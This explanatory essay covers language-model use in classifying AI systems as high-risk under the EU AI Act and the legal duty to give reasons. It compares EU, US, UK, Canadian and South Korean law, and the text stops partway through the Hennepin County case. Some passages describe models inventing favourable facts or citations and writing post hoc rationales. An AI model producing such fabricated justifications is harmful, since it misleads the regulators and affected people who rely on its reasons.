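# Using language models to classify AI systems as high-risk, and the legal duty to give reasons

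## How AI systems are classified as high-risk and where language models come in

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages up to 2028. The Act bases legal obligations on risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page divides into four levels: a short list of banned practices such as social scoring, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. High-risk AI systems are those subject to the Act's strictest obligations short of a ban. The Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts CVs for recruiters or rates people's credit.

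The provider, meaning the firm or body that develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, is the first to have to classify it. A national regulator, the market surveillance authority, may later disagree, and either of them may have to give reasons in writing. Classification mostly involves comparing the provider's documents about its product with the Act and its annexes, so a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is an obvious tool for it. A model can produce a label and a page of justification in seconds, but it is harder to determine whether that page can satisfy a legal duty to give reasons. The answer depends partly on what the legal test involves.

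### Article 6, step by step

Article 6 sets out the test for whether an AI system is high-risk. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, on its help site for the Act, breaks the test into a six-step checklist. A hypothetical firm that sells universities a program for handling admissions applications will serve as an example.

The program must first be an AI system. Article 3(1) defines one as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A program that has learned from past admissions to predict who will graduate meets this definition, but a script that averages grades by a fixed formula probably does not.

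The next step is to establish the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Under the same guidelines, a ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. The classifier therefore has to consider all the materials together, because a language model given the terms of service but not the sales brochure may lack the evidence that decides the classification.

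Two routes lead to the high-risk label. The product route, Article 6(1), covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices or lifts. It applies when the system is a product under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The EU narrowed this route in July 2026 by amending the Act. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Systems that solely serve convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An outside assessment required only for a reason such as radio interference no longer makes a system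 high-risk either.

University admissions software is not a regulated product, so the other route applies in this example. Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Determining who gets into a university is one of the listed uses.

### The exemption, and the rule on profiling

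A provider can still escape the label. The Article 6(3) exemption, which the Commission calls the "filter", applies to a system in a listed use that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must be able to point to at least one of four conditions. The system's intended job has to be:

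- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of something a human has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task for an assessment that matters to a listed use.

These conditions are open to interpretation. The law firm Freshfields cites turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, adds classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations, as long as the system does not assess the specific case. Based on those examples, a program that copies grades from scanned transcripts into a table could plausibly qualify for the exemption. A program that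 also flags "weak" transcripts is harder to classify, because the flag may influence the person who reads the file.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the EU institutions have never presented a method for calculating it. They also note that providers have fewer obligations at lower risk levels, so if providers are left to choose the method, some may adjust it until their system is rated low-risk, which the paper calls "risk hacking". A written justification for the exemption is therefore an argument about the meaning of disputed terms, usually made by a provider that wants its system to be exempt.

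Under the rule reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system in a listed use "shall always be considered to be high-risk" if it profiles natural persons. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their performance, behaviour or economic situation. If the admissions program ranks applicants on their predicted success, it is very likely profiling them, which would make it high-risk regardless of the four conditions.

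Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an article on a law blog, reports the Commission's view that having a person involved makes no difference to whether a system is high-risk, since it cannot change what the provider intends the system for. Human involvement can still be evidence that one of the four conditions for the exemption holds, for example that the system only prepares an assessment which a person then makes. Any kind of classifier could miss this distinction, because "an admissions officer makes the final decision" sounds like a reason for the exemption but is not enough on its own.

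### What the provider has to write down

Under Article 6(4), a provider who considers that a system in a listed use is not high-risk must document that assessment before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, register the system, and give the documentation to a national authority on request. This duty applies only to systems "referred to in Annex III". A provider who concludes that its product falls outside the list altogether does not have to document that conclusion, although it can be just as debatable.

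The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the duty to register in the EU's database but shortened the form. In their recital on the change, the legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but aim to make it more proportionate. They deleted points 7 and 9 from the relevant list of required entries. In the 2024 text, point 7 was a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considers the system not high-risk, and point 9 was the list of member states where the system is available.

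After the second deletion, the provider must still enter in the register which of the four conditions it relies on, but its reasons stay in a private file that an authority has to request. Competitors, journalists and the people the system affects can see the condition but not the reasons for it, so fewer people can notice if a language model wrote those reasons badly.

The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. Article 6 is among the postponed provisions, so the duty to document an exemption is delayed too. The legislators attributed the postponement to delays with technical standards and national authorities. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according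 to that month's update of the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025).

The last step of the checklist concerns systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that type and model only after a significant change in its design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a firm has a product in a listed use, how it describes any update released after 2 December 2027 may therefore affect whether the rules apply.

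### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 6(5) requires the Commission to explain these rules with practical examples. The deadline was 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The Commission published a draft on 19 May, with parts on general principles, the product route and the listed uses. The part on listed uses, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (European Commission, 2026), covers the exemption in about seven pages, with separate headings for profiling, the provider's self-assessment and protection against circumvention.

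As of early December 2026, the final text does not seem to exist yet, so anyone classifying a system is working from a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covers the Commission's work on the Act up to 24 November and mentions no adoption.

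Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission states in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines will still carry weight in practice. In its briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them, and Secure Privacy advises providers who depart from them to keep a record of their reasons. The guidelines' worked examples help a language model, since models are good at matching cases to examples. But the Commission warns that the examples are not exhaustive, and a system that superficially resembles an example may differ in the one respect that determines its classification.

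### How a language model produces a label and its reasons

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is after a given text. It writes by selecting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. To classify an AI system, a user supplies a prompt with a description of the system, an instruction such as "decide whether this is high-risk under Article 6 and give reasons", and perhaps the legal text. The model continues the prompt with a label and a generated rationale, the text meant to serve as the reasons. It produces both through the same token-by-token process, without a separate component that first applies Article 6 and then records the analysis.

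Whether the rationale can influence the label depends on which the model writes first. Given a prompt $x$, a model that writes the label $\ell$ first draws it from $p(\ell \mid x)$ and then draws the rationale $r$ from $p(r \mid x, \ell)$. The rationale is then post hoc and cannot have influenced the label, because it did not exist when the model drew the label. If the model writes the rationale first, it draws $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$ and then $\ell$ from $p(\ell \mid x, r)$. The rationale is then part of the input for the label and can influence it, but whether it did is an empirical question.

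Many current models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that precedes the answer and that the user may see only in part or not at all. The model may reach the label there and write the visible rationale afterwards, even if the rationale appears above the label in the answer.

On its own, a language model relies on patterns from its training text. This is a weakness for questions about the AI Act, which changed in July 2026, because most writing about the Act gives the old dates and the old definition of a safety component. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The Austrian broadcasting and telecommunications regulator RTR explains how it works in the documentation for its *AI Act Chatbot*. Software first searches a collection of documents for passages close in meaning to the user's question, comparing them as vectors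 (lists of numbers that stand for meaning). It then adds those passages to the prompt, and the model generates an answer from the enlarged prompt.

Retrieval gives the model the current law, provided that someone keeps the collection up to date and the search finds the right passage. The facts about the admissions program still come from whoever types in the description, and if that person leaves out the ranking feature, retrieving legal text will not supply it.

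### Who decides when a model is involved

"Using a language model to classify" covers at least three arrangements, and the law may well treat them differently.

In one arrangement, a human classifies the system and a language model drafts the assessment. For example, a compliance officer at the admissions firm concludes that the program only reads transcripts, and asks a model to write this up as an Article 6(4) assessment. The officer already has reasons for the conclusion. The danger is that the officer signs a draft containing other reasons, perhaps better ones, that the officer never considered.

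In another arrangement, the model recommends a classification and a human adopts it. The officer pastes in the product documentation, receives "not high-risk, narrow procedural task" with three paragraphs of support, checks the answer and accepts it. The officer's contribution is the checking, so the value of the arrangement depends on how much checking they do. The finished document may not show whether that took two days or two minutes.

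In the remaining arrangement, the model's output is the classification. A firm could build a model into its release process to label every new product and file a rationale without human review. An authority could in principle do something similar with the thousands of entries that a public register may eventually hold.

The existing public tools are far from that last arrangement. RTR's chatbot answers questions about the Act in German, drawing on the text of the Act and the publications of RTR's AI Service Desk. It runs on Mistral Small 3, a fairly small model from the French company Mistral. RTR describes the answers as initial assistance without legal consequences. This settles their legal status but does not control how people use them. A provider who describes a product to the chatbot and copies the reply into a compliance file has moved into the second arrangement, regardless of what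 RTR intended.

RTR has also published a classification of the chatbot itself, an example of a regulator's written reasons. RTR concludes that the chatbot is an AI system, that no prohibition applies, and that it is not high-risk because it is not a safety component, an Annex I product, or a use listed in Annex III. The conclusion looks right, but the reasoning on Annex III is half a sentence that does not go through the listed uses, and a language model could easily have written it.

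The European Commission has its own tool, the *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, which it presents as a beta version meant to clarify the Act's obligations and requirements. The Commission does not explain on the tool's page whether the answers come from a fixed questionnaire, a language model or both, and no public description of the mechanism has turned up elsewhere. This omission is odd because firms may cite the tool's results to regulators.

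A checker can work without a language model. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, consists of numbered questions with boxes to tick, and each answer determines the next question. Unlike a language model, the flowchart always gives the same result for the same answers, and the path through it is a complete record of how that result was reached. But the user has to do the difficult part, since one of the questions is simply whether the system falls within a high-risk category.

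As far as public sources show, no authority uses a language model to issue binding classifications. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so market surveillance authorities have had almost nothing to classify, and a firm that lets a model fill in its compliance files has no reason to announce it. The EU is also open to some automation in this area. The 2026 amendments direct the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, to offer an automated tool for a related document, the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers must complete before they use a high-risk system.

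## Who must give reasons for a classification

An explanation of why an AI system is not high-risk can come from a provider, which writes it for its own files, or from a public body, which writes it when making a decision that affects someone. A language model can draft either explanation, and the drafts may share paragraphs, but only the public body has a legal duty to give reasons.

A firm with a duty to document must create a record and produce it on request, while a public body with a duty to give reasons must state the grounds of its decision so that the person affected can decide whether to challenge it and a court can check it. If the admissions firm's file lacks detail, a regulator may examine the product more closely. A court can annul the regulator's decision because its statement of reasons lacks detail, even if the classification was right.

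### The provider's file

Under Article 6(4) of the Act, as reproduced in *Chapter III* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider "shall document its assessment". The Act sets no template, length or minimum content for the file, so the content has to follow from what the provider must prove.

The European Commission's draft guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider, who can use the exemption only by demonstrating that one of the four conditions holds. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Suppose the admissions firm says that its program only improves something a person has already finished. Under the draft, a person must have completed an activity that led to a result, and the program must improve that result without materially changing it. The file therefore has to identify the activity and the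 result, and show what the program does to them.

It must also address profiling and any other software that uses the program's output. Under the draft, AI systems whose joint output materially influences an individual decision count as one system, even if a single module would qualify for the exemption on its own. A language model that receives only one module's documentation can therefore write a convincing but incorrect case for exempting it.

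The European Commission also states that there is no separate assessment of significant risk beyond the four conditions. A language model asked to justify a "not high-risk" label may well write about bias testing, encryption and human oversight. Those claims may be true and make the product sound safe, but they do not show that any of the conditions holds.

Besides the national authorities, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the file through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. They have this right under the 2026 amendments, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). An applicant whom the software helped to reject has no such right under the Act and can see only the public register entry. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission had proposed to end registration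 for exempted systems, but the legislators kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the entry includes the name of anyone who submits it on the provider's behalf, but not whether software wrote the assessment.

A public body that builds its own AI system is a provider too, as RTR is for its chatbot. If such a system were in a listed use, the body's Article 6(4) file would be a self-assessment like any firm's, because the file is not a decision addressed to anyone.

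### The penalty for misclassifying

Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a provider that misclassifies a high-risk system faces fines if it did so "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, or if it fails to bring the system into compliance within the period the authority sets. A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time avoids a fine under Article 80.

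The purpose behind the label therefore matters, and the use of a language model could count for or against the provider. A firm has a reasonable case that it did not intend to circumvent the rules if it gave the model full documentation and believed the wrong answer it received. It has no such case if it rephrased its product description until the model answered "not high-risk" and the authority obtains the prompts.

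Article 99 of the Act caps fines for breaches of a provider's main obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms and, since 2026, to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A separate cap of €7.5 million or 1% applies to fines for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. If a generated rationale includes an invented fact about the product, the provider risks the second fine when it hands over the file, even if the classification is correct.

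If a provider has no file at all, the penalty that a national authority can impose depends on its country's own rules, because Article 99(4), which lists the breaches subject to the €15 million ceiling, does not mention Article 6(4). By contrast, the AI Office can fine the firms it supervises for infringing any applicable provision, under the amendments on EUR-Lex.

### When an authority re-examines the label

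Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority overrule the provider. If the authority has "sufficient reason" to think that a system the provider exempted under Article 6(3) is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. It therefore cannot ignore the guidelines, even though they are not binding.

If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to bring the system into compliance and take corrective action. If people also use the system in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. A provider that does not act in time may face restrictions on the system or its removal from the market.

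As written, Article 80 covers only providers who rely on the exemption. If the admissions firm had instead concluded that its product was outside the listed uses, the authority would have to use its more general powers. Article 80 has applied since August 2026, but it will have no practical effect until the postponed classification rules apply.

The duty to give reasons comes from the EU's general law on product inspections, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which the AI Act extends to AI systems. Article 80 of the AI Act does not mention reasons. Under Article 18 of the 2019 regulation, any measure, decision or order by a market surveillance authority "shall state the exact grounds on which it is based". The authority must send it to the firm without delay, with information about the available remedies and their time limits.

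The firm also has a right to be heard before the authority decides, with at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the firm as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. For the admissions firm, an order to treat its program as high-risk cannot consist only of the label and a citation of Annex III. The authority has to explain, for example, that the "weak transcript" flag influences the person who reads the file, and the firm must have had a chance to dispute this.

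The AI Office handles some cases instead of a national authority. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) describes how the amendments widened the Office's remit. With some exceptions, it now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) if the same corporate group developed both the model and the system. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The national authority would still supervise the admissions firm's program if the firm built it on another company's model, but the AI Office would normally be responsible if the model's developer sold the same kind of program.

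Firms supervised by the AI Office have the Article 18 rights and more specific ones. According to the amendments on EUR-Lex, the AI Office must communicate preliminary findings before it decides that a firm has broken the rules, and must give the firm access to the file, except for confidential information and internal documents. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it must close the proceeding by a formal decision and publish the main content. Article 80 has no equivalent requirements for national authorities. An authority that evaluates the admissions program and agrees with the provider can apparently stop there, unless national law requires more.

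### The Commission's duty, and how far it reaches national authorities

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which must give reasons under the EU's constitutional rules. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. These duties apply even where the AI Act does not mention reasons.

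The Commission is most directly involved in classifying general-purpose models, not AI systems. Articles 51 and 52 create a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities or reach are great enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this criterion or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission must reject the argument if the provider has not sufficiently supported it. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as the number of users.

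A model can therefore receive the label with or without a decision. If a provider notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold and does not contest the label, it applies by law and nobody has to explain it. If the Commission rejects the provider's argument or designates a model itself, it makes a decision and owes reasons under Article 296. Article 94 of the Act, as reproduced in *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* by the compliance firm Prighter, also gives these providers the Article 18 rights to exact grounds and a hearing. A provider whose model was designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. Providers and the Commission could both use a language model to write their texts, but only the Commission's text is a statement of reasons that the EU courts can review.

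The Court of Justice held in *YS and Others* (2014) that Article 41 of the Charter addresses the EU's institutions, not the member states. National authorities must still give reasons when they apply EU law, because the Court treats this duty as a general principle of EU law. In *LS Customs Services* (2017), the Court held that the duty required customs authorities to explain their choice of method for valuing imported goods.

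The older case of *Heylens* (1987) shows the purpose of the principle. French authorities had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma. Their decision gave no reasons and referred to a committee's negative opinion, which gave none either. The Court held that the trainer had to be able to learn the reasons, because he could not otherwise defend his right to work in France or judge whether going to court was worthwhile. It limited this duty to final decisions, excluding opinions and other preparatory steps. A market surveillance authority clearly must give reasons when it reclassifies a product, but probably not when it reads a provider's file and takes no further action.

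### The United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom

US federal agencies have a modest general duty to explain themselves. Under section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency that denies a written request made in connection with an agency proceeding must give prompt notice and usually include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". Section 706 does not mention reasons, but in practice it requires more explanation. It directs courts to set aside arbitrary or capricious agency action, and an agency that cannot reasonably explain its action is likely to lose.

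Federal agencies classify their own AI uses by risk, but no general federal statute requires them to label private AI systems as high-risk. Under Memorandum M-25-21 (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The label triggers safeguards such as testing before use. Agencies have labeled 445 of their 3,611 reported AI uses high-impact, or about 12%.

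Courts probably cannot review the other 88% directly. The APA generally allows challenges only to "final agency action", which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) must complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. A label in an internal inventory changes how the agency must manage its software, but it does not decide anyone's benefits or visa. Courts also do not normally let outsiders enforce the executive branch's internal management instructions. A person who loses a benefit can challenge that loss under section 706 and argue that the agency relied on an unreliable tool. The missing "high-impact" label would then be evidence at most. In this respect the label resembles a provider's Article 6(4) file, even though a public body wrote the label.

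Under Article 33 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a business must check in advance whether its AI is "high-impact", and it may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. The minister can consult an expert committee. The EU AI Act has no procedure for formal confirmation, but a provider in doubt can put questions to the European Commission's service desk or to a market surveillance authority, as the Commission suggests in its draft.

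Article 33 does not itself require the minister to give reasons. Any such duty would have to come from South Korea's general Administrative Procedures Act, which requires an agency to give its grounds for a "disposition", an official act that affects someone's rights or duties. It is debatable whether a confirmation is a disposition. Even if it is, the Act exempts decisions that grant an application in full. If a firm asks the minister to confirm that its product is not high-impact and the minister agrees, the firm might therefore receive no explanation, although people affected by the product might want one.

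The United Kingdom has no general statute that sorts AI systems by risk, and its common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords said there was no such duty but held that fairness can require reasons in particular circumstances. It decided that prisoners serving mandatory life sentences were entitled to know the minister's reasons for setting the minimum period they would serve.

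Later cases leave it arguable whether an official must give reasons for a classification. In the *Institute of Dental Surgery* case (1994), a court allowed a funding council to rate an institute's research without explaining the rating, because the rating was a matter of academic judgement. Classifying an AI system under a legal test seems less like academic judgement, since an official can say which part of the test the system failed. *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire* (2017) is more useful to outsiders, because a local resident brought the case. A council had granted planning permission for a football stadium against its own officers' advice, and the Court of Appeal required it to give reasons even though the applicant had got what it wanted.

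### When an authority simply accepts the file

Suppose a market surveillance authority asks for the admissions firm's file and receives three fluent pages that a language model wrote. An official reads them, finds them convincing and does nothing more. The legal position depends on whether the authority was already required to evaluate the system.

If the authority had no sufficient reason to doubt the label, Article 80 did not require it to evaluate the program. Because the authority made no decision, it does not have to give reasons, and the generated rationale remains the only explanation of why the program is exempt. This is probably lawful, but it is the most worrying case in practice, because a more persuasive file makes the authority less likely to see a reason to look further.

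If the authority did have sufficient reason, for example because a university had reported that the program ranks applicants, it must carry out an evaluation. It may agree with the firm and use the firm's arguments after testing them, but just reading the firm's account of its product would hardly count as an evaluation.

The closest precedent is *Technische Universität München* (1991). A German university wanted to import an electron microscope duty-free, and the Commission refused because it thought an equivalent instrument was available within the Community. It had relied on a group of experts whose opinions it always followed but who lacked the necessary technical knowledge. The Court of Justice held the decision invalid, ruling that an authority with discretion must examine all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. If the Commission could not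 simply adopt the view of its own advisers, an authority should have even less freedom to adopt the view of the firm it supervises. The precedent differs from the case of the admissions program in that the university had lost and so had a reason to sue, whereas the only party the authority deals with over the program is satisfied.

### Who can challenge a finding that a system is not high-risk

The provider can challenge a decision that goes against it, and Article 18 requires the authority to explain how. The Act gives everyone else much weaker rights. A rejected applicant has an interest in whether a system is classified as high-risk, because the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions applies only to high-risk systems. The applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, as can anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. The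 authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the reply to give reasons. National law largely determines whether the applicant can sue the authority for failing to act.

If a national authority suspects that a firm supervised by the AI Office has broken the rules, it can send the Office a reasoned request for action. According to the amendments on EUR-Lex, the Office must reply within four months, stating either that it intends to act or why it will not. A citizen who complains about one of the firm's products has no equivalent right.

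If the AI Office published its decision to close a case, outsiders would have a decision to challenge, but they would have trouble getting a court to hear the challenge. Under Article 263 TFEU, a person can usually challenge a Commission decision that was not addressed to them only if it concerns them directly and individually. The Court of Justice has interpreted this strictly since *Plaumann* (1963), requiring that the decision affect them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. One of several thousand applicants whom the software assessed is unlikely to meet that test. In the US, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) similarly established a presumption that courts cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce.

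Suing the provider may be more promising than suing the regulator. A provision that has applied since 27 July 2026 lets approved consumer organisations enforce the AI Act through collective lawsuits under the EU's Representative Actions Directive. If applicants count as consumers, an organisation could ask a national court to find that the admissions program is high-risk and that the provider is selling it unlawfully. The court would then examine the classification itself, and the provider would have to defend its file, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

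All of this depends on someone outside knowing about the exemption. Police, migration and border-control systems are registered under the European Commission's *Article 49* in a non-public section of the database. People affected by those systems may have the strongest reasons to contest a "not high-risk" label, but they cannot look up whether a provider has claimed one.

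## What an adequate statement of reasons contains

If a market surveillance authority orders the admissions firm to treat its program as high-risk, the order must state exact grounds, and a court may have to decide whether those grounds are adequate. Article 18 does not explain what makes them adequate. No court seems to have reviewed a classification under the AI Act yet, so judges will probably borrow from older cases on other subjects. The leading cases in four legal systems set similar tests, but the tests differ in which defects in the reasons they allow.

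| Leading case | What the reasons must show | What courts tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| United States: *State Farm* (1983) | The agency examined the relevant data, considered the factors Congress intended and every important aspect of the problem, and drew a rational connection between the facts it found and its choice | An explanation of less than ideal clarity, if the court can reasonably make out the agency's path |
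| EU: *Sytraval* (1998) | The institution's reasoning, clearly and unequivocally, so that the people affected can learn the reasons and the court can review them | Brevity where the context fills the gaps, and silence on plainly secondary points |
| UK: *South Bucks v Porter* (2004) | Why the official decided as they did, and what they concluded on the main issues in dispute | Short reasons, and gaps that do not substantially prejudice the challenger |
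| Canada: *Vavilov* (2019) | Justification, transparency and intelligibility | Imperfect reasons, and silence on minor arguments |

*State Farm* concerned the US highway safety agency's decision to withdraw a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency reasoned that carmakers would nearly always choose automatic belts that passengers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court held the withdrawal arbitrary, most obviously because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An authority could write an entirely accurate order about the admissions program and still make the same mistake, by discussing at length whether the program performs a narrow procedural task and never considering whether it profiles applicants.

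The *State Farm* test covers both the decision and its explanation, whereas EU law separates them. *Sytraval* concerned the Commission's rejection of a complaint about French subsidies to a company owned by the post office. The Court of Justice treated missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, which EU judges must raise even if the challenger does not. Whether the reasons are correct is a question about the substance of the decision, which the challenger has to raise.

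Suppose the order says clearly that the admissions program ranks applicants, when it only copies grades into a table. The firm knows why it lost and the court can check the claim, so the authority has given reasons. The authority should still lose in court, because the reason is false. Fluent text therefore helps an authority meet its duty to give reasons without making the decision more accurate. The microscope case, *Technische Universität München*, showed that the authority also has to do the work behind the decision. The Court also faulted the Commission in that case for not hearing the university.

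The UK test is probably the most forgiving. In *South Bucks v Porter*, a planning inspector had allowed a Romany woman to keep her mobile home on protected land, partly because of her poor health, and the local council complained that his reasons were inadequate. The House of Lords upheld his decision, holding that reasons must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the official misunderstood the law, but that judges should not be quick to find such a doubt. An order that applied the pre-July 2026 definition of a safety component would immediately raise one.

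In *Vavilov*, a Canadian official cancelled the citizenship certificate of the Toronto-born son of two Russian spies. The Supreme Court found her interpretation of the statute unreasonable because she had not justified it against the rest of the law. Caselaw Ninja's *Reasonableness Review* reproduces the central passage, which requires a decision to have coherent reasoning and to be justified in light of the relevant facts and law. The stated reasons must justify the outcome, and it is not enough that somebody could have justified it.

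The same court later applied this to precedents. According to Mondaq's *Don’t just do it—justify it*, one fault of the decision in *Pepa v. Canada* was that it did not explain why the precedents it relied on applied to the case. A generated classification is likely to have the same weakness, because a model can easily find an example in the Commission's guidelines that resembles the product. The order must also explain why the resemblance matters legally.

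### Where generated text passes and where it fails

Intelligibility is the easiest requirement for a language model to meet. Given Article 6 and a product file, a model will usually produce a well-ordered text that cites the rule, covers the four conditions and states a conclusion. An official with a heavy caseload may write something shorter and harder to follow.

Specificity is harder to achieve. An authority might write, "Having reviewed the technical documentation, the authority finds that the system materially influences decisions and therefore poses a significant risk." This sounds like a reason, but it would fit hundreds of products, and the admissions firm could not tell from it which feature to change. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court warned that reasons which repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and then state a conclusion rarely help anyone understand a decision. Livingstone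 and Konkin (2022), in *Words, words, words … are not enough to constitute reasons*, read an Alberta appeal ruling as giving officials the same warning.

A model given few details about a product can write little except boilerplate. When an office sends everyone the same template, two recipients can discover this by comparing their letters. A model's boilerplate is harder to spot because the model can reword the same empty paragraph for every product.

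If an official generates the order from the original file and leaves out the admissions firm's response, the order cannot answer the firm's objections. If the prompt includes the response, a model can list every objection and reply to each, which overworked officials often do not manage. But a reply may record a disagreement without resolving it, as in "The provider submits that the flag is advisory; the authority considers that it influences the outcome." None of the four tests requires an answer to every point, so a text that answers eleven minor objections but not the decisive one is worse than a short text that answers the decisive one properly.

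Some US agencies already use AI to process objections. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a generative tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that judges whether each public comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. Counting the comments in each category may be useful for planning, but the count leaves out what the opponents said, and under *State Farm* one comment that identifies an overlooked problem can matter more than thousands that merely object.

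A more serious problem is that a model may state facts that are not in the file. Asked to justify an exemption for the admissions program, it might write that "admissions officers routinely override the flag". This is plausible and supports the exemption, but nobody may have checked it. The US test requires a connection between the choice and the facts that the agency *found*, and an invented fact cannot provide one. The firm knows its own product and will notice an invented fact that hurts it, but one that favours it may go unchallenged.

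Invented sources are easier to detect because anyone can look up a citation. Courts in the United States and India have dealt with official decisions that cited invented sources.

### Hennepin County v. HHS

The US ruling is *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 19 August 2026. Congress had set aside $101 million for programs that reduce teenage pregnancy. After administrative costs, three quarters of the money was for repeating programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest was for testing new ones.

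On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two funding notices with new conditions. Every recipient would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", by which HHS meant understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education group sued.

The notices cited seven articles. According to the plaintiffs' declaration, five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. The court quoted this count and observed that some of the studies seemed either not to exist or not to support the claims, which it called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The court did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI.

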